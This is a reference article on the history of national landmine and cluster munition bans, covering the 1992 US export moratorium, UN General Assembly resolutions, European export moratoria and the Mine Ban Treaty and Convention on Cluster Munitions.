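# National landmine and cluster munition bans and the treaties that followed

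## The weapons, the two treaties and the earlier rules

Anti-personnel mines are explosive charges that go off when a person steps on them, touches them or comes close. Cluster munitions are bombs, shells and rockets that open in the air and scatter many small explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Both keep killing civilians long after the fighting has moved elsewhere. Most states have now banned both by treaty, anti-personnel mines in the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 (also called the Ottawa Treaty) and cluster munitions in the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty, and five European states left the Mine Ban Treaty between December 2025 and February 2026.

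Both treaties followed decisions by individual countries, which from 1992 onwards stopped exporting or using landmines or cluster munitions, or banned them altogether. Coalitions of willing governments then wrote the treaties outside the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the agreement under which states had dealt with such weapons until then. They did this partly because of how the weapons work and partly because of how CCW members make decisions.

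### Mines

The most common anti-personnel mine is a small buried charge under a pressure plate. A footstep pushes the plate down and fires the fuse, and the blast destroys the foot or leg. Other types throw metal fragments when someone walks into a tripwire, and a bounding mine jumps to about waist height before it bursts. The victim sets off all of these mines, so a farmer can trigger one five years after a ceasefire as easily as a soldier can.

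An antivehicle mine carries a much bigger charge than an anti-personnel mine and normally needs the weight of a car or a tank to set it off. Armies have often laid the two kinds together. In the Second World War, German engineers ringed their antitank mines with anti-personnel mines to stop enemy soldiers from walking up and lifting them. They also fitted anti-handling devices, which explode when somebody tries to move the mine. An antitank mine with such a device can kill the person who disturbs it, which blurs the distinction between the two kinds, but the Mine Ban Treaty does not ban it.

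Detectability was one of two technical properties of mines that recurred in the debates of the 1990s. Deminers rely heavily on metal detectors, so plastic mines are harder for them to find. *The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (Mathews, 2001) lists the greater use of plastics among the changes since the 1970s that made anti-personnel mines a worse problem. Manufacturers also made the mines smaller and cheaper, and armies could scatter them from the air instead of burying them by hand. A government that wanted to keep its mines could address the objection to plastic by agreeing to put enough metal in each mine for a detector to find.

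The other property was self-destruction, meaning that the mine blows itself up after a set time, perhaps days or weeks. If the mechanism works, the field is then clear. This appeals to an army because it keeps the barrier during the battle and leaves much less behind. But the mine is as indiscriminate as any other while it is live, and some mechanisms fail. A rule that permitted only such mines would also have been hardest on poorer armies with stocks of simple mines. The main dispute before the 1997 treaty was whether governments should make mines safer or give them up, and almost the same dispute arose later over cluster munitions.

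### Cluster munitions and their duds

The M26 is a well-documented example of a cluster munition, an unguided American artillery rocket with a range of 32 to 38 kilometres. According to Human Rights Watch (2006), each rocket scatters 644 submunitions over an area of about 200 by 100 metres. This type of submunition drives a slug of molten metal downward to pierce armour, while its casing breaks into fragments that can kill or wound within four metres. Armies value these weapons because one launcher can hit many targets at once, which exposes fewer guns and aircraft to return fire, and because an outnumbered force can use them to wear down a larger one.

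GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes two ways the fuse can fail. The submunition tumbles for one to one and a half seconds after the rocket expels it, and in that time a fluttering ribbon must shake an arming screw loose. If the screw stays tight, the submunition hits the ground unarmed. It must also land at an angle of roughly 65 to 90 degrees, which wind or uneven ground can prevent. Staff at the test range attributed about half of the duds they analysed to the screw and about a fifth to the angle. Soft ground and trees also make duds more likely.

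A launcher holds 12 rockets, and GAO found that crews generally fired the full load. (The typical volley in the account by Human Rights Watch is six, which would halve the figures below.)

- 12 rockets × 644 submunitions = 7,728 submunitions
- at a 2 per cent failure rate, about 154 duds
- at a 23 per cent failure rate, about 1,777 duds

Both rates come from the US Army's acceptance tests, in which it fired samples from each production lot. But the Army got the higher rate from rockets it had chilled to −25°F, and it kept no record of how many submunitions failed in the 1991 Gulf War. However, four lots had failure rates about as high at normal temperatures, up to 25 per cent, and the Army withdrew them. Other official figures fall in between. A 2005 Pentagon report gave 5 per cent for this submunition, an earlier one gave 16 per cent, and British tests gave 5 to 10 per cent. Even at 5 per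 cent, a full launcher load would leave 386 duds. A single rocket would leave 32, or one in every square of about 25 metres a side.

A dud submunition has failed to explode on impact but may still go off if touched or knocked, so it endangers whoever finds it much as a mine would. GAO counted at least 25 US military personnel killed by their own side's submunitions in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army attributed 16 of those deaths to improper handling, including the deaths of two members of a medical company whose soldiers had collected duds as souvenirs. Some ground units stopped advancing because they feared the duds ahead of them. The weapon's developers had given little thought to these dangers before 1989. They had expected to fire the rockets at a Soviet army advancing through Europe while American troops defended, so they did not expect those troops to have to cross the contaminated ground.

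A dud submunition was not legally a mine, because the CCW's rules on mines apply to munitions designed to explode through the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle, and submunitions are designed to explode when they hit the ground. A ban on mines therefore did not cover cluster munitions, however many duds they produced, and the campaign against them had to start again with a separate treaty.

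Here too, building a better fuse was a technical alternative to a ban. The Pentagon later adopted a policy of a 1 per cent dud rate, but at that rate the launcher above would still leave 77 duds per full load. The policy also does nothing about rockets already in store. When the Army improved the arming screw in the early 1990s, production was nearly over, and under 1 per cent of all the rockets received the new part.

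### The CCW and its mine protocol in 1992

The CCW grew out of a disagreement in the 1970s. Mathews describes one group of states, among them Sweden, Norway, Switzerland, Egypt and Mexico, that wanted to prohibit weapons they thought especially inhumane. The United States, the Soviet Union and their larger allies resisted, or wanted to move the subject to another forum. The result was a framework treaty with a separate protocol for each type of weapon. Protocol I prohibits weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect in the body, Protocol II covers mines and booby-traps, and Protocol III covers incendiary weapons. Governments adopted the treaty and its protocols in October 1980, and they came into force in December 1983. Cluster munitions had come up in the discussions, but no protocol covered them.

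The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1980), which is Protocol II in its original form, bans no type of mine. It regulates where and how armies may lay them:

- Armies may not direct mines at civilians or place them indiscriminately, and must take "feasible" precautions, a word that expressly takes in military considerations.
- In a town or village away from ground combat, they may lay mines by hand only close to an enemy military objective, or with protection for civilians such as fences, sentries or warning signs.
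- They may scatter mines from aircraft or artillery only in an area that contains military objectives, and only if they can record the location accurately or if each mine has a mechanism to neutralise it.
- They must record minefields that they planned in advance. For all other minefields they need only "endeavour" to do so.

The rule on scattered mines was loose. An army that could record their location did not have to fit them with a self-destruct mechanism. If it chose the mechanism instead, the mines had to become harmless when the army expected them to have served their purpose, but the rule set no fixed number of days and no maximum failure rate. No rule required mines to be detectable.

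The protocol restricted only the use of mines, so a state could join it and still make, store and sell as many as it liked, to any buyer. It applied to wars between states and, by a special clause, to struggles against colonial or racist rule, but not to ordinary civil wars, where much of the mine-laying of the period took place. The members extended Protocol II to internal conflicts only in 1996, and the other protocols then in force only in 2001 (International Committee of the Red Cross [ICRC], 2023). The original protocol did not provide for monitoring or require states to punish soldiers who broke the rules. By the end of 1991 only 29 states had joined, and the United States was not yet one of them.

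Mathews thinks armies would have caused far less suffering had they followed the provisions, and that the main problem was that too few states joined and too few complied. This is only partly persuasive, because several of the reasons he gives, such as the exclusion of internal wars and the lack of any monitoring, are gaps the negotiators left in the text. A rule about careful mine-laying also depends on the conduct of every unit in the field, usually with no outsider watching, whereas an inspector could at least visit a factory or depot.

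### Decision by consensus

The protocol could be improved only by consensus, which in disarmament talks means that no member present formally objects. This is a weaker condition than unanimity, because a state may dislike a text, put its reservations on record and still let it through. In practice the chair presents a text and asks whether any delegation objects. If one does, the chair has to change the text or drop it. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, describe how this can give a single state a veto. They add that delegations with the same objection can stay silent once one of them has raised it, so a blocked proposal that appears to have one opponent may have a dozen.

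Neither the CCW nor its rules of procedure contain the word "consensus". Tim Caughley of the UN's disarmament research institute, writing for Disarmament Insight (2011), pointed out that the convention requires only that members adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", which in 1980 meant by consensus. Some governments had opposed a strict consensus rule in 1980 and, by his account, merely reserved their position. But consensus became the established practice, and a UN document from the preparations for the 2001 review conference affirmed that members had always proceeded that way and had never decided anything by vote.

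A serious argument for consensus is that rules about weapons matter most to the states that have them, and those states are more likely to take part, and to comply afterwards, if nobody can outvote them. Jean Pictet, vice-president of the ICRC, argued in 1976 that modest results with general agreement were far better than projects that "look dazzling on paper" and prove worthless in practice. The drawback is that the least willing state limits what the others can agree on. For this reason, states that wanted a total ban on anti-personnel mines could not get one at the CCW's review conference of 1995 and 1996. The conference that adopted the Mine Ban Treaty a year later allowed a two-thirds vote where consensus failed.

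### What the two treaties prohibit

The Mine Ban Treaty forbids its members ever to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines, or to help anyone else to do so. The ban includes self-destructing mines. Members have four years to destroy their stocks, apart from a small number for training. They have ten years to clear mined ground, and the other members can extend this deadline. Governments adopted the text in Oslo on 18 September 1997 and opened it for signature in Ottawa on 3 December 1997. It entered into force on 1 March 1999.

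The Convention on Cluster Munitions has the same list of prohibitions and adds duties towards victims. Members have eight years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land, and they can request extensions to both deadlines. The convention's definition of cluster munitions excludes weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, seeks out a single target, and carries electronic devices to destroy or disable itself. The M26 rocket falls far outside this exclusion. Governments adopted the convention in Dublin on 30 May 2008 and opened it for signature in Oslo on 3 December 2008. It entered into force on 1 August 2010.

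### Four steps and what they cost

A state can give up a weapon to varying degrees, any of which might be called a "ban". These degrees differ considerably in what the state loses and how easily it can reverse its decision.

An **export moratorium** suspends sales abroad. The manufacturer loses foreign customers and the government can no longer do friendly countries the favour of supplying them, but the country's own army keeps its mines and shells and can buy more. A moratorium is also easy to reverse. In July 1982 the Reagan administration announced that it would stop new exports of cluster munitions to Israel, after finding that Israel might have broken the terms of supply by using them against civilian targets in Lebanon. According to Human Rights Watch, it quietly lifted the ban in November 1988.

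A **use moratorium** constrains a country's own armed forces. Commanders have to plan without the weapon and may need another way to guard a border or stop an armoured column. The government keeps its stockpile, however, so it can resume use as soon as the suspension lapses. A country that expects no war may give up almost nothing, so its moratorium is weak evidence of what it would do under attack.

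In a **comprehensive national ban**, parliament outlaws the use, production, acquisition and transfer of a weapon, and sometimes its possession. The cost depends heavily on what the country owns. The United States reported a stockpile of 5.5 million cluster munitions with about 728.5 million submunitions in October 2004, and Human Rights Watch thought even that count incomplete. By November 1992 the US Army had withdrawn ten production lots of M26 rockets with high failure rates. Nearly half of the remaining lots still missed its 5 per cent failure-rate goal, but the Army had no plans to withdraw those lots, which GAO valued at about $1.5 billion, because of the high cost. A small country with a few thousand old shells faces a much smaller bill. Any state that legislates alone gets no matching promise from its neighbours, and it may find itself at odds with allies who still use the weapon.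 A later parliament can also repeal the law.

A state that joins a treaty gets matching promises only from the other members. In return, it must meet deadlines and report to other governments on its stocks and clearance work. Under both treaties, a withdrawal takes effect six months after the state gives notice, but a state that is in an armed conflict at that point remains bound until the conflict ends.

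## The United States export moratorium of 1992

The United States made the earliest of these national decisions, an export moratorium, which was also the least demanding kind. Senator Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, and Representative Lane Evans, an Illinois Democrat and former Marine, attached it to the annual defence bill. The bill authorised a year of military programmes, so a president could have blocked the moratorium only by vetoing those programmes too. President George H. W. Bush signed the bill on 23 October 1992 as Public Law 102-484. The moratorium became section 1365 of the US Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1993* (1992), in a subtitle headed "Other Matters".

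### What the law stopped

The moratorium originally ran for one year. It barred the government from selling anti-personnel mines, financing their sale or transferring them under the Arms Export Control Act, which governs American arms sales abroad. The government also could not license private exports of the mines or supply them as foreign aid.

Congress defined anti-personnel landmines broadly to include mines that their victims set off, booby traps, and hand-placed munitions that a soldier fires by remote control or that go off after a set time. The definition therefore covers the Claymore, an above-ground mine that throws fragments when a soldier triggers it. It makes no exception for self-destructing mines, although the Pentagon had been replacing its older mines with them since the 1970s.

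The State Department applied the law through a notice in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official gazette, on 18 November 1992. As Human Rights Watch's *Export and Transfer of Landmines*, a briefing of August 2005, records, the notice suspended all licences, sales and transfers of mines designed for use against people, "regardless of method of delivery". The suspension was to last "until further notice", so it had no end date, whereas the law did. (The US State Department's *State Department Chronology on Humanitarian Landmine Action* (2003) has the government banning exports first and Congress formalising the ban afterwards, but the law came almost four weeks before the notice.)

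The moratorium still allowed American forces to buy, store and lay mines, and companies to make them. No American company was producing anti-personnel mines in March 1998, but Multinational Monitor's *Fields of Nightmares* (1998) attributes this to the military's stores being full, with an estimated 14 million mines. In 1997, Human Rights Watch had asked 47 American companies to promise to stay out of mine production in future, and only 19 agreed.

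### How much trade was left to stop

Congress stated in section 1365 that the United States was "not a major exporter of landmines". This was true of the years just before 1992 but badly misleading about earlier decades.

Two totals circulate for American exports between 1969 and 1992. Multinational Monitor's is 4.4 million anti-personnel mines to at least 34 countries, and the 2005 briefing's is over 5.6 million to 38 countries. Both come from Human Rights Watch, since one of its researchers wrote the 1998 article. The larger total rests on government records that the organisation obtained in 1994 under the Freedom of Information Act, and it breaks down as follows:

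- about 4.14 million mines without a self-destruct mechanism
- about 80,000 self-destructing mines
- about 1.36 million Claymores

Excluding Claymores lowers the sum to 4.22 million, which accounts for most of the difference between the totals. Neither publication explains the remaining gap of about 180,000 mines. The smaller figure is better for comparison with the Mine Ban Treaty, which does not cover Claymores that a soldier fires by command, while the larger fits the moratorium, because section 1365 did cover them. Neither is a full count of American exports, because the 2005 figures leave out companies' direct sales to foreign buyers.

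By 2005 deminers had reported American anti-personnel or antivehicle mines in at least 29 countries. Twenty-one states that had given up anti-personnel mines had declared stocks that included 2.9 million American ones, twice as many as came from China, the next largest supplier. That year a State Department official told critics that nearly all the mines being cleared were non-American. Both the official's claim and the deminers' reports can be true, since a type of mine can turn up in many countries without being common in any of them.

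By 1992 the trade had almost gone. The State Department had approved ten commercial export licences in ten years, worth $980,000 in all, and the Pentagon had approved the sale of 13,156 mines in five years, worth $841,146. A year later, the US Congress's *Landmine Moratorium Extension Act of 1993* (1993), a bill that Leahy introduced and Evans matched in the House, put government sales over ten years at 109,129 mines. The periods do not line up perfectly, but together the figures imply roughly this:

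- early to mid-1980s: about 96,000 mines in five years, or 19,000 a year
- late 1980s to 1992: about 13,000 mines in five years, or 2,600 a year
- average for 1969 to 1992, Claymores included: about 230,000 a year

The moratorium ended a trade that had already shrunk to around 1 per cent of its long-run average. Export licences and government sales together were worth about $266,000 a year. Alliant Techsystems, the main American manufacturer, won $336 million in Pentagon contracts for mine production between 1985 and 1995. That sum includes antitank mines, but its yearly average is still more than a hundred times the value of the exports. Manufacturers had little reason to fight the law as long as the Pentagon could still buy from them.

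### Seven laws and a permanent ban

On 22 July 1993, Leahy and Evans introduced bills to extend the moratorium for three years, so that it would outlast the CCW review conference, which nobody expected before late 1994. The leaders of both parties in the Senate sponsored Leahy's bill. The Senate voted 100 to 0 for the extension, and Congress put it into the next defence authorization act.

Congress then extended the moratorium five more times. CustomsMobile, a website that reprints the US Code, lists every amendment to the section, and most of the periods can be worked out from the editors' notes there. *Landmines*, an August 1998 report by the Congressional Research Service, gives the length of the 1993 extension.

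| Signed | Period, counted from 23 October 1992 | Runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October 1992 | 1 year | October 1993 |
| 30 November 1993 | 4 years | October 1996 |
| 12 February 1996 | 5 years | October 1997 |
| 30 September 1996 | 8 years | October 2000 |
| 29 November 1999 | 11 years | October 2003 |
| 10 January 2002 | 16 years | October 2008 |
| 26 December 2007 | 22 years | October 2014 |

The first renewal came about five weeks after the original period expired. Going by these dates, only the State Department's open-ended notice blocked exports between late October and the end of November 1993. Each later renewal came at least eight months before the previous period expired.

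On 17 January 1997 the Clinton administration announced that the United States would "observe a permanent ban on the export and transfer" of anti-personnel mines. This ban was presidential policy, so a later president could drop it without asking Congress. In 2005 Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the Bush administration had kept it. Congress renewed the statutory moratorium three times after the announcement, perhaps because its members wanted a ban that did not depend on the president.

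The statute probably did restrain the executive in at least one period. *Defense News*, a trade newspaper, reported in July 1995 that the Clinton administration would allow sales of some high-technology mines if the export ban expired in 1996. These mines self-destructed, and the administration was promoting them abroad as an interim step towards eliminating anti-personnel mines. Congress extended the ban twice in 1996, and self-destructing mines were never exempted.

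### The mines sent to Ukraine

In late 2024 the Biden administration sent Ukraine anti-personnel mines of the kind the Pentagon calls "non-persistent", which are built to destroy or deactivate themselves. FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group that campaigns for a total ban, describes the transfer as the end of a 32-year American ban on exports.

The statute had most likely lapsed ten years earlier. Section 1365 in the US Code still gives a period of 22 years from 23 October 1992, which ended in October 2014, and the list of amendments stops in 2007. Congress could have renewed the ban in a separate law, which would not appear in that list, but if it did not, the administration had no statutory ban to override. Mine exports after 2014 still needed the government's approval, as other arms exports do, and whether to refuse it was a matter of policy. Biden's policy of June 2022 had clearly ruled out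 such transfers, according to FCNL, and his administration acted against it.

The United States broke no obligation under the Mine Ban Treaty because it is not a member. Ukraine is a member, so the treaty forbids it to acquire or use even self-destructing mines.

Supporters of the transfer argued that the self-destruct mechanism makes these mines much less dangerous to civilians. An Army officer told the Congressional Research Service in the 1990s that more than 99.9 per cent of American scatterable mines become harmless, because they self-destruct after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days and the battery runs down in any that do not. FCNL cites a 2002 GAO report that found such mines had failed in the 1991 Gulf War at 150 times the rate the Pentagon had reported. A mine that fails to self-destruct may still go dead when its battery runs down, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but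 a deminer who finds one cannot assume that it is harmless.

"32 years" is nearly right as a description of what the United States did, and the known exceptions are small. The government gave Canada 140 mines in 2001 to test protective equipment for deminers. In fiscal year 2004, the State Department reported the sale to Germany of 32 canisters, each holding five antivehicle mines and one anti-personnel mine. Unlike the Mine Ban Treaty, Section 1365 has no exception for transfers for training and research in mine clearance. Human Rights Watch asked the government for years how it justified these transfers and got no answer.

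The figure overstates by about ten years how long the United States was legally bound. A law prohibited exports for 22 years, apart from the gap in 1993. For the next ten years, restraint depended on whoever was president, and it ended when an administration decided that a country at war needed the mines.

### From exports to use

The sponsors of the export law saw it as a first step towards a ban on use. On 16 June 1995 Leahy introduced a bill to stop American forces from using anti-personnel mines for one year. By the time of the speech in the Congressional Record's *Support for Congressional Leadership Against Landmines* (1995), he had 45 co-sponsors, eight of them Republicans. The bill exempted Claymores, antitank mines and minefields along international borders, including the border between North and South Korea.

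In August 1995 the Senate adopted the use moratorium by 67 votes to 27 as an amendment to a defence bill. According to the Los Angeles Times's Reuters report, *Senate OKs 1-Year Ban on Land Mines*, this version also called for an end to transfers of American military equipment to countries that exported mines. The moratorium became law through a different bill, as section 580 of the foreign aid appropriations act signed on 12 February 1996. It was to last one year from 12 February 1999.

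Those three years gave the Pentagon time to find substitutes and to campaign against the law. Its practical objection was that three of its main systems for scattering mines mixed anti-personnel and antitank mines in the same load. If anti-personnel mines became illegal, the Army would also lose about two-thirds of its scatterable antitank mines, by one officer's estimate, including all those it could drop from aircraft. The Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that replacing mines in Korea with soldiers and other weapons would take 17,000 more troops. In a classified report in September 1997, the Joint Chiefs reportedly predicted 15 to 35 per cent more casualties, depending on the theatre of war.

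In April 1996, 15 retired generals and admirals urged Clinton to renounce mines altogether. They included Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War. Alfred Gray, a former commandant of the Marine Corps, said that American mines killed more Americans than enemies. But in September 1997, 24 retired officers wrote against signing the Mine Ban Treaty. By then, every serving member of the Joint Chiefs had signed a letter opposing a unilateral ban on use.

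The evidence on military value was thin, and the most precise numbers in the debate came from models rather than combat. The Army relied on simulations and training exercises, in which advanced mines lowered its own casualties and raised the enemy's by a factor of two. Its casualty forecast rested on secret war plans that outsiders could not check. When GAO later looked at the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon gave it no data showing that American mines had caused enemy casualties or restricted enemy movement, according to FCNL. Mines could still have been useful in Korea, where American and South Korean troops expected to defend against an invasion.

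By mid-1998 the administration wanted the law repealed. In May the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked the Senate Armed Services Committee for relief from the moratorium. That month Clinton's national security adviser wrote to Leahy that the United States would sign the Mine Ban Treaty in 2006 if the Pentagon had found suitable alternatives by then. In view of that, he asked Leahy to support repeal.

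The moratorium on mine use, due to start in February 1999, probably never took effect. The State Department's chronology includes details as minor as the comic books that warned Bosnian children about mines, and it has entries for January and March 1999, but none for the start of the moratorium. This evidence is only indirect, but it is consistent with the administration's plan to keep self-destructing mines for several more years.

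Every senator voted to extend the export law, which cost about a quarter of a million dollars a year in lost sales. More than a quarter of the senators who voted opposed the use moratorium, which would have changed how the Army planned to fight. It could not begin for three years, and the whole military leadership opposed it before then.

### An example to other states

Congress intended the export moratorium to influence other countries and wrote that purpose into the law. Section 1365 states that the United States "should set an example for other countries" in negotiations on an international agreement against mine exports. The 1993 bills repeat the phrase, adding "continue to". Two years later Leahy gave the same reason for the use moratorium, arguing that nothing significant would happen without American leadership.

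However, in 1992 Congress wanted an international ban only on sales and exports, with further limits on use, production and possession. Leahy and Evans went further in their 1993 bills, which made it American policy to seek an eventual end to making, owning and using anti-personnel mines.

By 2005, Human Rights Watch had found that there had been almost no trade in anti-personnel mines since the mid-1990s. Forecast International, a defence market research firm, had predicted in 1996 that other suppliers would take over the American exporters' customers and that China would remain the largest producer. The American moratorium cannot have caused the drop in trade by cutting off supply, since there was so little American supply left to cut. If it contributed, it did so by influencing other governments. France had announced a halt to its exports by July 1993. A later bill in the same Congress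 lists eight governments that announced export moratoria after the American one, along with a unanimous call for such moratoria from the UN General Assembly.

The United States soon lost its lead in restricting landmines. In 2004 the Bush administration proposed an international ban on exporting mines that do not self-destruct, which would have left the trade in self-destructing mines legal. Several members of the Mine Ban Treaty replied that they could not accept a standard weaker than their existing one. The proposal was also weaker than the moratorium Congress had imposed on American exporters in 1992.

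## Export moratoria in other countries after 1993

A year after Congress suspended American mine exports, the Clinton administration asked other governments to do the same. On 11 November 1993, the US representative introduced a draft resolution in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The committee's report, *General and complete disarmament* (1993), lists 41 original sponsors and 25 that joined later. The sponsors included France, Belgium, Sweden and Japan, as well as heavily mined countries such as Afghanistan, Cambodia and Mozambique. Britain, Germany, Italy, Russia and China were not among them. The committee adopted the draft without a vote on 18 November, and the full Assembly adopted it, also without a vote, on 16 December as resolution 48/75 K.

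### What the Assembly asked for

In a resolution published in January 1994, the UN General Assembly called on states to agree to a moratorium on mine exports and urged them to implement it. It asked the Secretary-General to report on progress at the next session and to suggest further limits on exports. The resolution did not specify how long the moratorium should last, and it set no limits on production, stockpiles or use. It was not binding, because General Assembly resolutions on disarmament are recommendations.

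The moratorium was to cover anti-personnel mines "that pose grave dangers to civilian populations". This phrase could describe all anti-personnel mines and give the reason for the moratorium, or it could refer only to the most dangerous ones, leaving governments free to sell the rest. The resolution does not define "grave dangers", and this vagueness probably helped it pass without a vote.

Several governments put their own readings on record as soon as the committee had decided. In the UN General Assembly's *Summary Record of the 28th Meeting* (1994), the British delegate, speaking for France as well, argued that Protocol II of the CCW permitted self-destructing mines as a legitimate means of self-defence. These mines therefore fell outside the resolution, and countries unable to make them should still be able to buy them. Russia's delegate accepted the resolution on the understanding that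 it would not affect:

- export contracts already signed
- mines for Russian troops stationed abroad with the host country's consent
- deliveries to countries with which Russia had collective security treaties

Those exceptions protected all of Russia's existing business and its future sales to allies. China's delegate said he would have abstained if there had been a vote, arguing that states had a right to obtain weapons for self-defence and that an export halt was too simple a remedy.

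Other delegates thought the resolution too narrow. Pakistan warned that a moratorium on exports alone could leave a few countries with a monopoly on using mines, and Ghana objected to a world in which some states "could be entrusted with weapons while others could not". Sri Lanka pointed out that a moratorium would stop governments from importing mines but not militant groups from making them, and that it might lead governments to start producing their own. Mexico wanted a universal treaty that would ban manufacture and require the destruction of stockpiles, and hoped to get it by revising Protocol II. All four countries nevertheless accepted the resolution.

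### The resolutions of 1994 and 1995

The UN General Assembly returned to the subject on 15 December 1994 with resolution 49/75 D, which added the "eventual elimination" of anti-personnel mines as a goal. President Clinton had endorsed the same goal in a speech to the UN that September. The Assembly expected states to move towards elimination most effectively "as viable and humane alternatives are developed", so a government that wanted to keep its mines could argue that the alternatives were not ready.

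The Assembly also moved the phrase about grave dangers into the preamble. The operative paragraphs, which contain the requests, now referred simply to moratoria on the export of anti-personnel mines. This made it harder to argue that the Assembly was asking only for a halt to sales of the worst types, but some governments kept that distinction in their own moratoria.

According to resolution 49/75 D, many states had declared moratoria as a result of the 1993 resolution, 48/75 K. The sponsors had an interest in believing this, but it was true of Italy at least, which told the Secretary-General that its moratorium applied the 1993 resolution. France, however, had stopped its exports before the Assembly acted.

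Resolution 50/70 O followed on 12 December 1995, again without a vote. The draft, the UN General Assembly's *Moratorium on the export of anti-personnel land-mines* (1995), differs from the 1994 text mainly in describing controls on production and stockpiling as necessary too, asking states to develop alternatives "on an urgent basis", and urging all states, including those outside the CCW, to comply with Protocol II immediately. It had 98 sponsors, more than twice as many as the American draft of 1993 had when it was introduced. Britain, Germany and Italy had become sponsors in 1994, as had Ghana despite its earlier complaint. Russia and China were still not sponsors.

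### How many states had a moratorium

The 1995 draft refers to "more than twenty-five States" with export moratoria. Stephen Goose, who directed the arms programme at Human Rights Watch, counted 31 in *International Law and Anti-Personnel Land Mines*, an article from the same month, the latest being Ukraine. In an Assembly debate that December, New Zealand's delegate still put the figure at "some 25", according to the United Nations press release *Assembly Calls on States to Assist in Mine Clearance* (1995). South Korea's delegate announced in the same debate that his country was joining these states.

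"More than twenty-five" is a minimum, so it does not contradict Goose's 31. Goose counted states with "some form of export moratorium", which includes those that had stopped sales of only certain mines or to only certain buyers, so a stricter definition gives a lower number.

The European Union's common moratorium of May 1995 made it harder to count moratoria because it applied to 15 countries, several of which already had their own. A list could include it once or 15 times. The ICRC's *Moratoria on exports of antipersonnel mines as of March 1996* (1996) has an entry for the Union as well as entries for Britain and Austria. The Secretary-General's reports compiled what governments sent him, and for the United Nations' *Moratorium on the export of anti-personnel landmines* (1996), Italy replied on behalf of the Union and its associated states.

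Lists could also be out of date. Austria announced in autumn 1995 that it had destroyed all its anti-personnel mines, but the ICRC's table of March 1996 still lists it as having stopped exports only to states not party to Protocol II.

The table below sorts the better-documented moratoria by scope. It draws on the ICRC, Goose and the Humanitarian Practice Network's *Campaigns to Ban Anti-Personnel Mines* (1994), an article for aid workers.

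| Government | Date | What it stopped exporting |
|---|---|---|
| **Comprehensive** | | |
| France, Belgium, Germany, Spain, Czech Republic, Slovakia, Israel, Argentina | by autumn 1994 | all anti-personnel mines |
| South Africa | by autumn 1994, permanent from late 1995 | all anti-personnel mines |
| Italy | September 1994 | all anti-personnel mines, until new international rules took effect |
| Ukraine | autumn 1995 | all anti-personnel mines |
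| South Korea | December 1995 | all anti-personnel mines |
| **Limited** | | |
| Switzerland, Netherlands | by autumn 1994 | mines for states outside Protocol II |
| United Kingdom | July 1994 | mines that did not self-destruct or self-neutralise |
| European Union | May 1995 | same scope as the British moratorium after March 1995 |
| Austria | by March 1996 | mines for states outside Protocol II |
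| Russia | by March 1996 | mines that did not self-destruct, for three years |

Italy's place in the table is debatable. Its foreign minister told the Assembly that the moratorium would cover "all transfers". But in the United Nations' *Moratorium on the export of anti-personnel land-mines* (1994), the Italian government adds that it would apply "according to the terms of resolution 48/75 K", whose phrase about grave dangers could narrow the moratorium. The broader reading is more likely because Italy had stopped authorising any mine exports in November 1993.

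### Britain, the European Union and Russia

Britain's first moratorium covered mines that lacked a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism. British campaigners called it cynical because the country had not exported such mines since 1985.

On 15 March 1995 the British government widened its export moratorium. David Davis, the responsible Foreign Office minister, set out the new terms in the House of Commons that May (Hansard, 1995). Britain would not export anti-personnel mines that did not self-destruct or that detectors could not find, because those types were "the most dangerous to civilians". It would also not export anti-personnel mines of any type to countries that had not ratified the CCW. Britain could still sell mines that met both technical standards to CCW members, of which there were 50 by that autumn.

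Davis's explanation comes close to a British definition of the Assembly's "grave dangers". It fits Britain's position in 1993, when its delegate treated self-destructing mines as a legitimate weapon that other countries should be free to buy. The rule about buyers also gave states that wanted British mines a reason to join the CCW, which had only 35 members in November 1993. But the approaching review conference was another reason to join, and nothing suggests that access to British mines made much difference.

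The EU's foreign ministers approved a common moratorium in April 1995 and, according to Hansard, formally adopted it on 12 May. Davis described it as identical in scope to the British one. France, Germany and Italy already went further, having stopped all exports. The moratorium set a minimum for the whole Union, which mattered for members with weaker national policies or none.

Britain extended its moratorium to all anti-personnel mines and all destinations in April 1996, as Hansard (1996) records, and the EU did the same on 1 October. In the Council of the European Union's *Joint Action of 1 October 1996* (1996), the member states also agreed to issue no new licences for technology that would let other countries make mines. This partly addressed Sri Lanka's concern of 1993, although a simple mine needs little imported technology. The Council cited the outcome of the CCW review conference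 as its reason for going further, and it committed the EU to working for a worldwide ban.

Russia's moratorium was the narrowest of the three. It stopped exports of simple mines for three years but, as the ICRC describes it, left Russia free to sell self-destructing mines to anyone. At the first session of the review conference, in Vienna in autumn 1995, Russia's delegates insisted on a 15-year grace period before new restrictions on mines took effect, to give the country's own forces time to comply.

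### What the exporters gave up

Italy is the most likely example of a country that gave up an active mine trade. Most of its mines came from one company, Valsella, which had its factory in Brescia. In August 1994 the Italian Senate instructed the government to introduce a moratorium, end production and support the workers in the affected plants. The foreign minister told the Assembly the following month that the moratorium "imposes an economic cost". By then the government had been refusing export licences for ten months, so the announcement itself stopped no further exports. Still, the Senate's concern for the workers suggests that the factory had business to lose.

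Elsewhere, the loss of trade was smaller or is hard to establish. Britain's July 1994 moratorium ended no current trade, and the American one had ended very little. Russia exempted its existing contracts in 1993. China, another large supplier, sponsored neither the 1993 resolution nor the 1995 draft.

The moratoria also did not cover mines that countries made for their own use. Goose estimated that some 50 countries produced about five million anti-personnel mines a year. Even if all 31 states on his list had been producers, about 20 producing countries would have had no moratorium. Mexico's delegate told the Assembly in December 1995 that export freezes and mine clearance were "only palliatives" while manufacture continued.

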